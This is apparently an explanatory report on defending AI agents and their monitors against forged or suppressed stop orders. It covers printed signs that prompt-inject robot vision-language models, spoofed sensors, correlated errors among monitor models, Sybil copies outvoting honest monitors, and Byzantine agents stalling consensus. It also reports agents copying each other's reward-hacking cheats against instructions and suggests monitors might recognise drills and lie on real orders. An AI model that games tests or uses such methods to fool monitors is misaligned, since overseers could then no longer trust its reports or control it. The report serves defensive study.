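Some newer robots use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. These robots can read a sign and may treat it as an instruction, so a printed sign can work as a prompt injection. Researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University tested this in a 2025 project called CHAI. Their misleading signs succeeded in up to 81.8 percent of tests with a driving model and 68.1 percent with a drone looking for a place to land. The signs also redirected a real robotic car.

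A sign can stop a car or robot from yielding to a pedestrian. The camera still records the person, but the model follows text on the sign that tells it to proceed. Robots can't ignore all signs, because a notice that a road is closed may be genuine.

Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, propose a layer of fixed rules between the AI agents and the vehicle's controls. The agents can suggest a manoeuvre, but the rules reject any that would bring the car too close to an obstacle or break limits on acceleration. The design is untested. It should work well against a sign that says "proceed", provided the rules use distance measurements that don't depend on reading the sign. It would do little against a false "stop" sign, because stopping rarely breaks such rules.

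### When stopping is dangerous

A factory robot can usually stop without endangering anyone, but a car that stops on a live road can be hit by the traffic behind it. In Bouferroum and colleagues' simulation, a car without MirrorGuard halted for a false obstacle, and the car following it crashed into it. *SoK* (2022), another review of sensor attacks, adds that hard braking can injure passengers and that a false object at a junction can hold a car there through a green light.

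Stopping to ask a person for help can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once, because there may not be enough staff free to answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of traffic lights that weren't working. Waymo said the cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of requests caused delays and added to congestion.

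A car can slow down on weak evidence of a person or obstacle and stop on stronger evidence, whereas the earlier threshold rule treated stopping as all or nothing. Slowing first reduces the harm from a forged obstacle because drivers behind have more time to react. It also gives the car more time to detect a person whom an attacker is trying to hide, and less distance to cover if it then has to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to stop from 60 kilometres an hour needs only about five from 30.

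Pulling over may be safer for a stopped car than staying in the lane, but only if the car has correctly determined that nobody is in the way. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

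## Whether the results for radio sensors hold for groups of AI agents

Just as a car can check one sensor against another, a developer could have several monitors (models that watch what an agent reads and does) vote on whether an order to stand down is genuine. The radio results would then suggest how many votes to require and how many false voters the group can tolerate. But those results hold only if most voters are honest, honest voters make errors independently, one adversary can't easily pose as many voters, and it later becomes clear whether the order was genuine. Researchers have tested parts of this on language models, mostly with quizzes, maths problems and coding tasks, so applying the findings to stop orders relies partly on analogy.

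### Models that make the same mistakes

Suppose $n$ reports each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. Their average has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}[1+(n-1)\rho]$, while the average of $m$ independent reports has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, 25 reports are worth about three independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because $m$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, or 3.3.

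Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

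People disagree about many of these items, which could inflate the correlation, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent voting, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. That figure doesn't apply directly to a vote on a stop order, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. The relevant measure for such a vote is how often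 both models are wrong at once.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two monitors accept forged orders with probabilities $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept the same forged order with probability

$$e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If two monitors each accept 10 percent of forgeries, that reduction would lower the rate at which both accept a forgery only from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving both monitors' error rates at the original correlation would lower it to 2.0 percent. The measured benefit of mixing families was also small. With one way of reading the models' internal states, the rate at which both models accepted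 a false claim fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't necessarily help either. In a small test of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, both with high confidence.

The effective number can also make a large panel look safer than it is, because it uses only the average correlation between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. No vote among the models' answers could have been right on those problems. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent.

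An attacker who finds a message that every monitor misjudges doesn't need to control any of them. These studies used ordinary questions, but an attacker can search for wording that works, so errors on forged orders could be more correlated than the errors in these studies. The KILLBENCH tests give some direct evidence, since the same plain stop order halted agents built on several different models.

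The remedy for radio sensors is to place them in different surroundings. For AI monitors, the equivalent is to give them different evidence as well as use different models. One monitor could read the order, another could check the account that sent it, and a third could contact the owner. None of the studies above tested this for stop orders, but the argument for it is good because wording that fools a language model does not change an account ID.

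### Agents that copy each other

An AI agent's answer can depend on what its neighbours report, unlike a radio sensor's reading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this using programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade agents to get around the test. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the previous code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

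A more controlled experiment varied the number of cheats marked as accepted in a team's shared record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6-terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Copying also depends on the task, since none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

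All of this concerns cheating, and Vaid didn't test deference. By analogy, an agent might treat a stop order as optional if it sees its neighbours carry on, or stop without checking whether the order is genuine if it sees them stop. Either way, the agents would be copying each other, so many votes could be worth little more than one.

By contrast, *MADBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents that debate before answering, found that compromised agents led at most 3.26 percent of the honest agents that started with the right answer to switch to a wrong one. One possible reason for the difference is that Vaid's honest agents had no permitted way to pass the test, so a neighbour's cheat offered them a way to pass that their own work couldn't.

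Sensors already have a remedy, which is to report separately to a fusion centre. A developer can likewise collect each monitor's vote before showing it the others' votes. Monitors should also be able to raise doubts before the group records a decision. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent had posted a warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated if a teammate's cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

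### Identities that cost almost nothing

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many voters. This is especially easy with AI agents, because copying one takes little more than computing time. Eleven copies can outvote ten honest monitors, and if the defender doubles the monitors, the attacker can keep the majority by doubling the copies.

How much the copies help an attacker depends on the voting rule. Under a majority rule, they can forge a stop or suppress one. If a stop needs a fixed number of votes, say three, the copies can forge a stop but can't suppress one, because the honest votes still count toward the three.

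A developer who runs all the monitors knows how many there are, so the problem arises mainly where agents from different owners meet, such as in an online market. Identity schemes for these settings give each agent a cryptographic key, so others can recognise it when it returns and attach a reputation to it. This doesn't limit how many identities someone can create, because anyone can generate more keys.

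Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, compare several identity schemes, assuming that adversaries can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. SPIFFE, an industry standard, certifies which machine or container is running but not which model. A framework by Huang and colleagues relies on trusted bodies to certify agents, so a compromised certifier could vouch for a substituted model. The LOKA protocol uses reputation scores and settles disputes by vote. Ramil and colleagues object that the protocol acts only after harm has occurred, and an attacker with enough identities might also win the vote.

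Ramil and colleagues propose combining a fingerprint of the model, checks on its behaviour, a key, and a signed link to a person responsible for what the agent does. The link is the most useful part against Sybil attacks, provided that the vote counts people instead of agents. The fingerprint is less useful because many honest owners may run the same popular model. Somebody must verify the owners, who must accept liability and may lose their anonymity, and an attacker could still borrow or steal other people's identities. Ramil and colleagues support the proposal with mathematical proofs from stated assumptions, which are weaker evidence than a trial against real attackers.

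Requiring a deposit for each agent could also make identities scarce. At $10 per agent, an attacker would have to deposit $10,000 to match 1,000 honest agents, but the honest agents' owners would have to deposit the same amount in total. Giving newcomers little weight, as some radio networks could do, works without deposits or named owners, but it only delays an attacker who registers identities well in advance.

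### Orders that come only once

Some systems of language-model agents already weight votes by reputation, according to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025). How reliable an agent's reputation is depends on how good the record is of who was right. Radio networks can build that record quickly because sensors observe the same channel repeatedly. Mistakes there also tend to be short-lived, because a secondary user wrongly kept off a channel can wait for the next round of sensing or try another channel, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

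A stop order may come only once. Suppose an honest monitor correctly judges whether an order is genuine 90 percent of the time, and a dishonest one 70 percent. Telling them apart, with about a 5 percent chance of mistaking either one for the other, takes roughly 40 orders that are later confirmed as genuine or fake. A sensor that reports once a second supplies 40 reports in under a minute, but 40 stop orders at one a month take more than three years.

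A developer can check many stop orders afterwards by asking the owner whether they sent them. To judge the monitors by the answer, the developer also needs a record of how each one voted. *MiniRep* (2026) gives two reasons why reputation transfers badly to debates between agents. The first is that only the group's combined answer is visible, not what each agent contributed. The second is that attacks such as a fabricated consensus can produce wrong answers that look reasonable. Recording separate votes addresses the first problem but not the second. An agent that has stopped for a forged order may appear to be behaving correctly, and if nobody asks the owner, the monitors that were fooled keep their good reputations.

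Radio networks can use test signals to check sensors, and drills would work the same way here. The operator would send genuine and forged stop orders at random times and score each monitor's vote, without waiting for real orders. However, a monitor might recognise a drill, vote correctly on it, and lie about real orders. Choi and Shin's radio sensors couldn't recognise the test signal, but a language model reads the whole message and may notice details that show it is a drill.

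Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that works even if nobody ever learns the truth. The developer asks each monitor to judge two opposite claims separately, such as "this order is genuine" and "this order is forged". A monitor that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two monitors both accept both claims, they share an error. In the researchers' data, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could establish that at least 11 percent were. It detects confused monitors but not ones that lie consistently.

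### Attackers among the voters

The blinding fraction of one half applies to a fusion centre, but agents that have to agree among themselves face a stricter limit. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites the classical result that $N$ agents can guarantee agreement despite $B$ Byzantine ones only if $N \ge 3B+1$, so seven agents can tolerate two. When that condition holds, a suitable procedure exists, but language models left to talk to each other won't necessarily follow it.

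Groups of AI agents often fail to agree even without attackers. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four to 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number, yet only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, compared with 15.8 percent for the smaller. Both are small by current standards, so today's best models may be more reliable.

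When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, agreement became even less likely. The attackers usually stalled the group until time ran out and rarely led it to a wrong value. If a vote on a stop order stalls, the agent follows its default. A disruptive voter may therefore be able to halt an agent that stops by default, or block a genuine stop order to one that continues by default.

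Several researchers have tried to limit the attackers' influence. Anand and Pappas had each agent ignore the highest and lowest numbers it received. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to confident agents, using either the confidence each agent stated or an estimate from the model's internal values. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had each agent score its neighbours' answers, discard the worst of those that scored below its own, and then revise its answer.

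| Experiment | Task | Attackers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and Pappas | Agree on a whole number | 4 of 19 | None | 30% of runs agreed |
| Anand and Pappas | Agree on a whole number | 4 of 19 | Ignore extremes | 100% of runs agreed |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ten school maths problems | 6 of 7 | Weight by internal confidence | 100% correct |
| Lee and colleagues | Competition maths | 3 of 7 | Weight by stated confidence | 10% correct |
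| Lee and colleagues | Competition maths | 3 of 7 | Score neighbours' answers | 93.3% correct |

The result with six attackers out of seven doesn't overturn the one-half limit. The attackers in that experiment were weaker models, and Zheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models tend to solve and weak ones to get wrong, which made it possible to identify the honest agent by its confidence. When Lee and colleagues' attackers claimed to be certain, weighting by stated confidence failed almost completely.

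Scoring the neighbours' answers worked much better, but the four honest agents had solved every problem correctly before they exchanged any messages. The method could therefore only limit the harm from attackers, and the honest agents would have done slightly better by ignoring everyone. Maths also suits this method because an agent can check an answer by working through the problem. An agent can't tell from the wording of a stop order alone whether an owner sent it, so the method should carry over only if each monitor has its own evidence.

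An operator can filter out extreme values without knowing the exact number of attackers. With the filter set for six attackers, every run reached agreement whether there were none, two or four. However, each set had only ten runs and used a small model, and the attackers pushed towards the extremes without knowing about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that attackers who stay within the honest range could evade it. A yes-or-no vote has no extremes to filter out, but monitors could instead report how likely they think the order is to be genuine.

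If most of the voters are attackers, the developer needs something other than a majority vote. Drills can still help because they assess each monitor separately. The OR rule can also help if suppression is a bigger worry than forgery, because under that rule one honest vote is enough to stop the agent.

None of these rules helps if an attacker controls the program that counts the votes, the equivalent of the fusion centre. In *MADBench*, an orchestrator assigns the tasks, combines the answers and operates the tools. A compromised orchestrator could override the debating agents' recommendations. Counting votes doesn't require a language model, so a developer can use ordinary code that doesn't treat its input as instructions.
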